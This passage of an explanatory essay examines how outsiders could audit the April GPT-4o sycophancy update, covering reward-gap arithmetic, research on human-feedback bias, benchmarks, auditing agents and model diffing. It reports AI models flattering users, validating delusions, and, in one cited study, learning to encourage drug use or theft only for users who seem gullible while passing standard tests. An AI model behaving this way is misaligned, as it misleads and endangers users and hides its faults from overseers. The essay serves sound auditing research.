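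Retraining would clearly identify the recipe in which the thumbs reward caused the whole effect. It would be much worse at separating the other two recipes that reach 34.4%, because 22.3% and 20.6% are so close that an auditor would need thousands of test responses per model to tell them apart. Yet these two recipes correspond to different explanations. In one, two changes outweigh an intact primary signal. In the other, the primary signal itself has weakened, which is closer to OpenAI's account.

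The optimisation strength, β, is also unknown. In this simple case only the product of β and the gap matters, so a gap of +0.1 with β at 2 also gives 34.4%. Training for longer on an almost harmless reward could therefore produce the same model as training briefly on a worse one.

The arithmetic also suggests how memory or fresher data could have weakened the primary signal. If engineers keep the total weight at 1 but give half of it to a new signal that scores agreement and correction equally, the primary signal's contribution drops from −1.0 to −0.5, and the rate rises from 13.6% to 20.6%. A neutral signal like this can't push the rate above the starting 30%, whatever its weight, because that would require some part of the reward to favour agreement.

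Fixing the sycophancy wouldn't show what caused it either. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from raising sycophancy: subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of each response that agrees with a false belief. The same penalty of 0.2 brings the rate back to exactly 30% in all three recipes that reach 34.4%.

### From people's ratings to a biased reward

In RLHF, the obvious source of a positive gap is the human raters. A rater usually sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to many such choices. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two responses' rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters pick the first over the second. If raters pick an agreeing response over a correcting one 60% of the time,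 the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the agreeing response gets a reward about 0.41 higher.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap equals the average of these log-odds over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit it, and raters whose choices follow the formula. If the choices depart from the formula, the gap is still positive as long as the raters' bias is large enough relative to the error in the fit.

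A reward can discourage agreement even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement is dangerous. Agreement then wins about 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, at −0.09. Raters who mildly enjoy flattery but firmly reject its worst forms can therefore produce a reward that discourages it. An auditor who only counted how often the agreeable answer won would wrongly conclude that the reward encourages agreement.

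Thumbs clicks don't fit this picture exactly, because each click rates one response instead of comparing two. OpenAI hasn't said how it turned clicks into a reward. If it trained a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses would be the difference in their thumbs-up rates. The covariance result applies in any case, because it takes the reward as given. The proof about comparisons applies more directly to users' choices between two responses, which OpenAI's researchers had reportedly also collected.

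### Do people reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

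The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually outscored the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers chose the best of 4,096 attempts for each sycophantic answer. Human raters generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

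Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised responses against this reward model. With best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though the model was already sycophantic when that training began. These results support the modest claim that human feedback contributes to sycophancy and does too little to remove it.

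Later work suggests the bias is even smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded responses in three public datasets by how much they agreed with the user, and recorded whether the user was right. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a website where people vote on chatbots' answers), and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which samples raters from five countries). Ties were the most common result in all three.

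Much of this preference is harmless, because a model should agree with a user who is right. For correct factual claims, the difference was more than 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. However, the researchers note that a model trained on many such examples may learn to associate reward with agreement in general.

### People who rate answers to their own prompts

In Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions, the human raters were not the people who held the mistaken belief. Someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT usually wrote the prompt, so any mistake in it is probably their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a reward learned from people rating answers to their own prompts should be more sycophantic than one learned from independent raters, because people may favour responses that match what they already believe.

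If they are right, results from paid raters understate the bias in a thumbs reward, and OpenAI added the kind of feedback most likely to have a positive gap. The best evidence is suggestive at most. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, whereas hh-rlhf's crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeing with mistaken moral and interpersonal claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference was stronger in Chatbot Arena and weaker in hh-rlhf when the stakes for the user were high.

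That is the pattern the conjecture predicts. But across all claims, hh-rlhf has the larger difference, and the datasets vary in their prompts, models and instructions as well as their raters. A proper test would compare the choices of prompt writers and strangers on the same pairs of responses.

Sycophancy can also increase without any ratings from users. Engineers often use a language model as a judge to score responses during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave such a judge scoring instructions that emphasised values like empathy and supportiveness, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on its scores for 1,000 steps. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, so a typical judge may have a smaller one. Still,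 an auditor who found that HH's reward favoured agreement couldn't assume that users' thumbs-up ratings were responsible.

The same researchers tested 14 models with a profile of the user placed just before the question. Across the models, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without any change to their weights. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim about memory, but it is a separate route to sycophancy, because the covariance result describes only what training does.

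### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues compared how three public reward models score agreeing with the user and correcting the user. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and compared the average rewards. The agreeing responses had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

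These rewards favoured correction on most prompts, so a model trained on them could become less sycophantic overall while getting worse on a third of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for a warm or confident style, because they produced the two sets of responses with different instructions, one asking for support and the other for accuracy. The reward models are also small, at 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

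The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to test whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model answer each prompt N times, and kept the response with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. The theory already implies this result if the gap is the same for both models' responses, so the experiment mainly confirms that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. This helps an auditor who has a company's reward model but not the model that the company trained with it.

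### Training on simulated thumbs

The closest published experiment to the April update came out five months before it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave a thumbs-up to replies that encouraged them. The model behaved almost faultlessly in that setting at the start, but within a few rounds of training it had learned to encourage them. In another setting, it learned to endorse users' political views however extreme they were.

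The researchers scripted the users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows that thumbs ratings can quickly overcome a model's earlier safety training when users have this bias, but not that real people have it. In a version where only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and behaved properly with everyone else.

We would expect this from the covariance result. The formula applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves. A thumbs reward can have a negative gap for the average user and a strongly positive one for someone who sounds lonely or gullible, and training will then push the model in opposite directions for the two. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard sycophancy tests. HH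 was far less selective, since ordinary users noticed its flattery over a weekend, but it could also have had a second, more targeted effect that nobody reported.

### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

Two recent studies challenge the assumption that sycophancy comes from preference training. One of them, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), tested three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers have released checkpoints from each stage of training. It ran three benchmarks on every checkpoint, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it echoes the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

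After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was less than half a point. The largest increase late in training came after the preference stage, when OLMo 3's score for echoing opinions rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

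None of this contradicts the covariance result, which takes the starting model's rate as given. If a preference dataset has a gap near zero, preference training should change the rate little. A high starting rate also leaves little room for an increase, and SmolLM3 was already echoing users' opinions 91.8% of the time after fine-tuning.

Human feedback may still have contributed to the sycophancy in the study. Yang and colleagues also scored the training data for sycophancy, and in all three model families the preferred responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones. This method could miss preference data that make a model more sycophantic without looking sycophantic. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from frontier models that had gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that the study traces to fine-tuning may be the effect of human feedback on those older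 models.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story, supplied a first verdict as if the model had written it, and then had the user disagree. They measured yielding as how much more often the model dropped the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. Most models yielded before any post-training. In one version of OLMo 3, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when developers added instruction-style data late in pre-training. Post-training then increased yielding in some models and reduced it in others, with a median change of 0.11. Because many things change at once between stages, Huang and Cai can identify when yielding appeared but not which change caused it.

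Both studies are more useful to an auditor for explaining the sycophancy GG already had than for explaining the increase in April. If GG and HH share the same pre-trained base, pre-training can't explain why one flatters more than the other. Neither study examined a reward based on users' clicks. A finding that ordinary preference training adds little sycophancy on average doesn't show how much an unusual mix of rewards can add.

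The studies strengthen one rival explanation of the April increase, that the model learned to flatter by imitation before any reward was involved. This could have happened if the supervised fine-tuning examples for HH included more flattering conversations than those for GG. The explanation would also fit the New York Times report about exchanges that users liked.

Huang and Cai's other main finding is more directly relevant to the April update. A model's post-training largely determines which questions it yields on, even when the total amount of yielding barely changes. In one of their stories, someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed with the verdict, the probability that Hermes 3 dropped it rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own assistant, built on the same base model, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. HH and GG may differ in the same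 way, so a test that reports only an average could miss much of what the update changed.

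## Testing the model from outside

An auditor with only a ChatGPT account could have measured HH's sycophancy while it was live and tested whether memory or the system prompt contributed. Both affect the model while it answers, so a user can compare replies with and without them. The auditor could not have made the same comparison for the thumbs reward, because it acted only during training, before any outsider saw the model. Nor could the replies have identified that reward as the cause, since many other rewards could have produced them.

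### Building the test

The audit starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated view. For example, both prompts ask whether honey is safe for a six-month-old baby (it isn't), but in one the user says they think it's safe, and in the other they say they think it's unsafe. The model should give the same answer both times. If its answer changes to match the user's view, the topic can't explain the change, because it's the same in both prompts.

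Business plans and poems have no correct answer, so the auditor varies who the user says wrote them. A model that calls a plan brilliant when the user claims it, but mediocre when the user attributes it to a stranger, is flattering the user. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users ran this kind of test on ChatGPT themselves by posing as a second person.

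Next, the auditor tests how the model responds to pushback by asking a question it gets right, objecting without giving a reason, and counting how often it drops the correct answer. This needs a control in which the user makes a neutral remark, because models sometimes change an answer even when no one objects. It also needs trials in which the model is wrong and the user supplies good information, to distinguish a model that resists baseless objections from one that resists all correction. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models with lower sycophancy scores were generally also more reluctant to change an answer when given useful evidence, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two tendencies among open-weight models.

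Personal-advice prompts cover cases where validation is dangerous, such as when a user wants to send a furious message or stop taking medication. The choice of topics matters a lot. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked its model Claude for guidance. According to figures quoted by Willison, it found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. An auditor who asked mostly about careers and budgets might have found little wrong with HH.

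The auditor then runs every prompt on the old and new versions, in a fresh conversation each time and through the same interface. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through their APIs and their consumer websites. The websites generally gave more sycophantic answers, in one case with odds 7.56 times as high. But on one measure DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API, where it excused both sides of the same quarrel 82.3% of the time, compared with 43% on its website. An auditor therefore couldn't compare API results for GG with chat results for HH, even with a standard correction. The same problem affects most published figures. A review cited by Klem and Peters found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested mainly through APIs.

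Thousands of replies are too many to read, so auditors usually have another language model score them against written instructions. Auditors shouldn't tell this judge which version wrote a reply, and people need to check a sample of its scores. For *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label 750 examples, and the judge agreed with the majority at least 83% of the time on every measure. That is good for such a subjective task, but a judge that is wrong in one case out of six could still obscure a small difference between versions.

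The judge must also be asked the right question. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used a judge to score 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models. Whether a response refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in the judge's sycophancy scores. A safety test that only counts refusals would miss most of the behaviour that people complained about in April.

### What the existing benchmarks would have caught

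Ready-made tests for sycophancy existed by the time of the incident. Georgetown Law links to two public sets of prompts, one of them from Anthropic. In the best-known part of Anthropic's set, which researchers call the Perez opinion sets after their lead author, the user gives a view on a contested question and then asks for the model's. SycEval, from early 2025, tests how a model responds to pushback. ELEPHANT, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in May 2025, after the incident, tests for what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. *Syco-bench* combines four shorter tests.

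| Benchmark | What the user does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Objects to an answer about mathematics or medicine, with increasingly elaborate arguments | Dropping a correct answer |
| Perez opinion sets | Describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions | Choosing the user's position |
| ELEPHANT | Asks for personal advice or describes a conflict | Validating the user, avoiding direct guidance, accepting a bad premise, or excusing someone who was in the wrong |
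| Syco-bench | Argues with a friend, takes a position, presents an idea, or voices a delusion | Siding with the user, shifting towards their position, preferring their ideas, or playing along |

SycEval would probably have been the least useful for catching HH. It uses school mathematics and medical questions, while the complaints in April were about praise and validation. HH could have kept its correct mathematics answers when users objected and still overpraised their business plans. SycEval found that models changed their answers to match the user's in 58.2% of cases overall, but this figure is easy to misread because it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Tech Policy Press reports that simple objections produced the most corrections, while objections with citations were the most likely to make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one.

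The Perez sets come closer, because a sycophantic model should side with the user on politics. But they record only a choice between two options, so a model that became much more flattering without changing its stated opinions would get the same score.

ELEPHANT best matches OpenAI's description of HH's behavior, which included validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. Across the eight models that Cheng and colleagues tested, 76% of replies to open-ended requests for advice offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human answers. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem 90% of the time, while humans did so 60% of the time. The human rate suggests that accepting the user's framing is often reasonable, so the change in score from GG to HH would be more informative than either score alone.

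GPT-4o was already using indirect language in 98% of its replies, so an update could hardly raise ELEPHANT's measure of indirectness, however sycophantic the update was. The validation and conflict measures had more room to increase.

The choice of benchmark could even have reversed an auditor's conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, and GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Scores on Syco-bench's four tests are also only weakly correlated. If an auditor had run one benchmark on HH and found no sycophancy, that would have been weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic.

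None of the first three benchmarks directly measures whether praise is out of proportion to merit, the fault that made the "shit on a stick" reply famous. Syco-bench addresses this by checking whether the model prefers an idea because the user had it. Keough included 50 prompts that demand praise for the user's intellect or abilities, and these drew the most sycophancy of any category. Combining prompts like these with ELEPHANT's advice questions would have been a sensible way to test HH.

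### Tests of GPT-4o itself

No controlled test of HH appears to have been published. Existing tests cover earlier or later versions, so they help estimate the underlying level of sycophancy but not the April increase.

Cheng and colleagues' test was the closest in time to the rollback. They gave GPT-4o 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit's users had blamed the poster in half of them. When GPT-4o had to give a one-word verdict, it excused 52% of the posters Reddit had blamed and blamed only 5% of those Reddit had excused, so its mistakes mostly favoured the user. When it could explain its verdict, those figures were 36% and 21%. The researchers used the API, where HH probably never appeared.

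In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler took up the question that most users cared about. He published it on 8 May, more than a week after the rollback, so he was asking about the restored version of ChatGPT. He also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, a question the company's postmortems don't answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic, whose tests included GPT-4o, reported some sycophancy in every model it tested from both companies except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April GPT-4o update, so the results are evidence of how common sycophancy was among models that had not been rolled back.

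*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, published in April 2026, reports the most detailed test of GPT-4o in the chat window, run around October 2025. The researchers wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, and had another model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded each reply. In the chat window, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour as it did in the chat window, and referred users to outside help a fortieth as often.

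Overt praise followed the same pattern, with an average intensity of 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in the chat window. Most of Klem and Peters' results went in the opposite direction, though the two studies used different models and definitions. The grading was noisy, with a correlation of only 0.41 between the two human graders on individual behaviours. With 14 conversations per condition, the study could detect large differences like these but not subtle ones.

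Journalists' checks were much weaker. Fortune described a screenshot from before the rollback in which GPT-4o encouraged a user who felt like "god" and a "prophet". After the rollback, a reporter at CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it answered that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. These exchanges are not a reliable before-and-after comparison, because the two users wrote different messages, each got one reply, and OpenAI had changed the system prompt as well as the model.

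Users' memories aren't a good substitute for dated transcripts either. One person quoted in the study of users' informal tests said the April release had been objective and that ChatGPT became overly agreeable in versions after May. That contradicts both OpenAI's dates and the complaints users made in April.

### Automated auditing agents

All these benchmarks test behaviours that somebody had already thought of. Automated auditing agents are meant to search more widely. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A person gives it a short instruction in plain English, such as to test how the model treats a user who is losing touch with reality. An auditor model then writes the scenario, plays the user, and adapts to each reply. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores each transcript on a list of concerning behaviours,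 so the people running the audit know which transcripts to read.

Petri could plausibly have found HH's sycophancy even if the auditor was looking for something else, because the judge scores every transcript for all the behaviours on its list. A behaviour missing from both the instructions and the list would be much easier to overlook. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour and writes many new scenarios to measure how often and how strongly it occurs. Anthropic demonstrated Bloom on delusional sycophancy, among other behaviours. An auditor of HH could have used Petri to notice the problem and Bloom to measure it.

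Neither tool solves the problem of access. Agents like these normally access a model through its API, but HH was available in the chat window. Klem and Peters have since released software that sends prompts to chatbots through a web browser and collects the replies, which would remove much of that obstacle for a future update. An agent also chooses its own questions during a run, so runs on two versions won't contain the same conversations. Once the agent has found something, the auditor still has to turn the finding into fixed prompts before comparing HH with GG.

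### Separating memory, the system prompt and the new model

The most informative outside experiment would test every combination of GG or HH, memory on or off, and the old or new system prompt. The auditor would use the same user prompts in all eight conditions. With memory on, every account would also get the same invented history, so that differences between users didn't distort the result.

| Explanation | What the experiment would show |
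|---|---|
| The new weights raised sycophancy | HH is more sycophantic than GG under both prompts, even with memory off |
| The system prompt was responsible, not the weights | HH and GG are equally sycophantic whenever they have the same prompt |
| The new weights made the model follow the old prompt's "vibe" line more closely | HH is more sycophantic than GG under the old prompt, but about the same under the new one |
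| The memory feature makes any version worse | Turning memory on raises sycophancy by about the same amount in HH and GG |
| The April update made memory's effect worse | Turning memory on raises sycophancy more in HH than in GG |

The last two rows would test OpenAI's hedged claim about memory and show whether the update changed memory's effect. Willison had been suspicious of ChatGPT's use of past conversations, and he could have used this experiment to find out whether he was right.

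The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference worth finding. To tell a sycophancy rate of 30% from one of 40%, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a two-sided 5% test, the auditor needs this many prompts in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance at those two rates. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, so telling 30% from 35% takes nearly 1,400 prompts per condition. The prompts also need to differ, because a model tends to answer the same question similarly each time. Asking 35 questions ten times each therefore gives less information than asking 350 questions once each.

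Eight conditions with 353 prompts each come to 2,824 conversations. That is also roughly enough to detect a 10-point gap between memory's effect on HH and its effect on GG, because the auditor can pool the results from both system prompts. It isn't enough to study each kind of sycophancy separately, because with 50 prompts in a category, an auditor could reliably detect a jump from 30% to about 57%, but nothing much smaller.

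Keough's audit of Gemini is a useful example for two of the three choices. It ran 350 prompts on eight model variants with no special instructions, a short instruction to challenge false premises, or a long reasoning procedure. On a scale from 1 to 5, average sycophancy without instructions rose from 1.90 in Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 in Gemini 2.5. Across all variants, the short instruction lowered the average from 2.21 to 1.16, and the long procedure lowered it to 1.42. A Gemini model assigned most of the scores, and the five people who checked a sample of them were Keough and members of his immediate circle, including three relatives. This is reason for some caution about the exact numbers, but the drop in sycophancy is large.

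A single instruction could reduce sycophancy by more than a model generation had added. So if HH became less flattering on the night of 27 April, after OpenAI edited the system prompt, that wouldn't show that the old prompt had caused the flattery. The new prompt also told the model to avoid flattery, which might work on a sycophantic model whatever had made it sycophantic. To isolate the effect of the "vibe" line, an auditor would need to test a third prompt, with that line deleted and not replaced. Only OpenAI could have tried that in ChatGPT, but anyone could try it on a version in the API, where developers write their own system prompt.

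The auditor would have had little time, because HH existed with the new system prompt for two days at most, and would also have needed results for GG from before 24 April. Half of the experiment remained possible for much longer. While GG was in the API, testers could have given it either system prompt and pasted in an invented user history to imitate memory. That would have shown how much the system prompt and memory can affect a GPT-4o model, but not how they affected HH.

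### Why replies can't identify the thumbs reward

If the experiment had shown that the new weights were responsible, the auditor would have reached the second level of the scale. The third level is to identify the training signal, which the auditor can't vary from outside. Clicking thumbs-down during the test wouldn't remove the effect of clicks from months earlier. The auditor sees only the finished model, and many training recipes can produce the same rate of sycophancy, as the worked example with reward gaps showed.

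One rival explanation came from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. He said that ChatGPT's makers had found users "ridiculously sensitive" when its memory feature described them in terms like "has narcissistic tendencies". In his account, reported by The Decoder, they hid the profiles and then trained the model to be extremely sycophantic. The Algorithmic Bridge inferred from this that OpenAI had told its paid raters to reward friendliness. If so, the flattery was deliberate and required no clicks from ChatGPT's users. Such training could produce a model that praises bad business plans, just as the thumbs reward could. So could a reward from an AI judge that favors warm answers, or training the model to imitate flattering examples.

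One reply is that different sources of feedback might produce different patterns of flattery. Because ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own questions, their ratings might favour a particular mixture, such as a lot of praise for personal projects but little agreement with their claims about chemistry. If so, HH's pattern of flattery could help identify the feedback that produced it.

Some evidence suggests that human preferences favour certain kinds of sycophancy over others. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public datasets of preferred and rejected responses. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept a bad premise or to suggest only passive steps. If HH had changed in the first two ways but not the other two, that would be consistent with training on human preferences.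 It wouldn't show that those preferences came from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because none of the three datasets consists of those ratings. GPT-4o's rate of indirect language was also so close to 100% that an increase would not have been visible.

The phrase "might help" appeared in 37% of GPT-4o's advice and in 18% of the advice from all the models together. Such distinctive wording can help identify which model wrote a reply, but to connect it to a reward, an auditor would have to know that other rewards don't produce it.

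To establish a convincing fingerprint, researchers would need a controlled comparison. They would train four copies of one starting model, using users' clicks for the first, paid raters for the second, an AI judge for the third, and flattering examples for the fourth. They would adjust the training until all four were equally sycophantic overall, since otherwise differences in the replies might only reflect how sycophantic each copy was. Then they would check whether someone could identify each copy from its replies alone, and whether the same clues worked on a different starting model. Only then would it make sense to look for those clues in HH. Outsiders could try this on open models, but they don't have OpenAI's click data or GG's weights, and the surviving HH transcripts are a poor sample because people mostly saved the ridiculous ones.

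An auditor could also ask the model why it is so sycophantic, but the answer would be very weak evidence about its training. A model has no record of its reward signals to look up, and it can produce a plausible explanation from what people have written about sycophancy in general. A model trained after May 2025 may also have learned OpenAI's explanation from the web and repeat it. HH's answers would be especially unreliable because a model that agrees with its users will tend to agree with their theories about it. The auditor can test for this by suggesting the thumbs reward as the cause in one conversation and the instructions to paid raters in another. If the model accepts both explanations, it is showing the same sycophancy the auditor asked about.

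The system prompt is an exception because its text is in the model's context during the conversation. Pliny the Liberator could therefore extract it, and other people could check his copy by extracting it again. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the model's answer about reward weights this way.

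## Comparing the update with the version before it

The methods described so far require the auditor to pick a behaviour and then test for it. In model diffing, the auditor first collects differences between HH and GG and then decides which ones matter. This would have suited the April update, because none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve it tracked sycophancy. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that diffing could "hypothetically" have flagged the behaviour before release. They didn't try it on HH, so the case for it depends on how well diffing has worked on other models.

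### Comparing what the models write

The simpler form of diffing needs only the two models' replies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did it in four steps:

1. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, a language model read the two replies and listed how they differed.
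3. They grouped similar differences, and a language model summed up each group as a claim, such as that one model gives shorter answers. They dropped a group if fewer than 65% of its differences pointed to the same model.
4. A judge model checked each claim on 500 fresh prompts. It saw the two replies in random order, without knowing which model the claim was about, and picked the one that fitted the claim better, or neither.

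The last step is essential, because a language model that has to list differences will produce some even for two copies of the same model. Kempf and colleagues score each claim on the fresh prompts in two ways:

frequency = prompts where the difference appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it points to the expected model / prompts where it appears

Suppose the claim is that HH praises users' ideas more than GG does. If the judge sees a difference in praise on 200 of the 500 prompts and picks HH as the one that praises more on 170 of those, the frequency is 40% and the accuracy is 85%. If neither model tended to praise ideas more than the other, the accuracy would be about 50%.

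Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to HH scores 0.1, as does one that appears on every prompt but points to HH only 55% of the time. The first might be encouragement to stop taking medication and the second a slightly warmer tone, so an auditor of HH would want to keep the two numbers separate.

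Kempf and colleagues used three more measures. Language models rated each claim from 1 to 5 for how interesting it was and for how abstract it was. The third measure, the acceptance rate, was the share of claims that held up on the 1,000 prompts that had produced them.

They then compared this procedure with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The researchers run the two models' replies through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and look for features that activate more often on one model's replies. This also works without access to the weights of either model being compared, because the activations come from Llama.

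| Models compared | Difference | Language-model method | Sparse-autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Found (frequency 3.4%, accuracy 100%) | Found (17.2%, 96.5%) |
| The same pair | Replies about a seventh as long | Found (82.6%, 94.2%) | Missed |
| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | The assumption about the user | Missed | Missed |
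| Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables | Found (11.4%, 96.5%) | Found (9.2%, 95.7%) |

The two methods were about equally good overall, though average interestingness was low for both, between 1.8 and 2.7. The language-model method's claims were more abstract, averaging 3.8 to 4.3 against 2.4 to 3.5, and more of them were usually accepted. For example, it described a Gemini version as using tables to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder picked up extra pipe and hyphen characters. For HH, the language-model method could produce "praises the user's ideas" where the sparse autoencoder produces "uses the word 'absolutely' more often".

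The Gemini comparison most resembles GG and HH, because both involve two releases of one commercial model. The claims about Gemini were also the least reliable. Average accuracy exceeded 87% for both methods on the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but on Gemini it was only 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the sparse autoencoder. Some of the findings were certainly real. By the researchers' own count, the newer version used tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and Google had not documented the change.

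An accuracy of 64% can easily be luck when a difference is rare. If a difference appears on 50 of the 500 prompts and has no real connection to either model, there is still about a 3% chance that it will point to the expected model on at least 32 of them. An auditor who tests 40 such false claims should expect roughly one to reach 64% by chance.

The failure on Gemma is more worrying for an audit of HH. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the model much opportunity to show its assumptions about the user, and even on those it rarely did. Ordinary prompts would probably have revealed HH's everyday praise, but might not have revealed how it replied to people in a delusional or reckless state. The auditor would need to add prompts from personal advice benchmarks, which again requires some guessing about the behaviour in advance. Kempf and colleagues don't think either method has been tested well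 enough to serve as a safety audit by itself.

### Comparing activations

Someone with the weights of both models can also look for differences that don't appear in the models' replies. The usual tool is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for two models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note, introduced the method.

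Both models read the same text, x, and the auditor records their activations at one layer, often in the middle of the network. The crosscoder converts each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then reconstructs each model's activations separately. Feature j has strength fⱼ(x), direction gⱼ in GG and direction hⱼ in HH. Training minimises:

loss = ‖error for GG‖² + ‖error for HH‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖gⱼ‖ + ‖hⱼ‖)

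The first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors. The third is a penalty, with weight λ, that keeps most features inactive. After training, the auditor compares the lengths of each feature's two directions:

Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖hⱼ‖ − ‖gⱼ‖) / max(‖hⱼ‖, ‖gⱼ‖))

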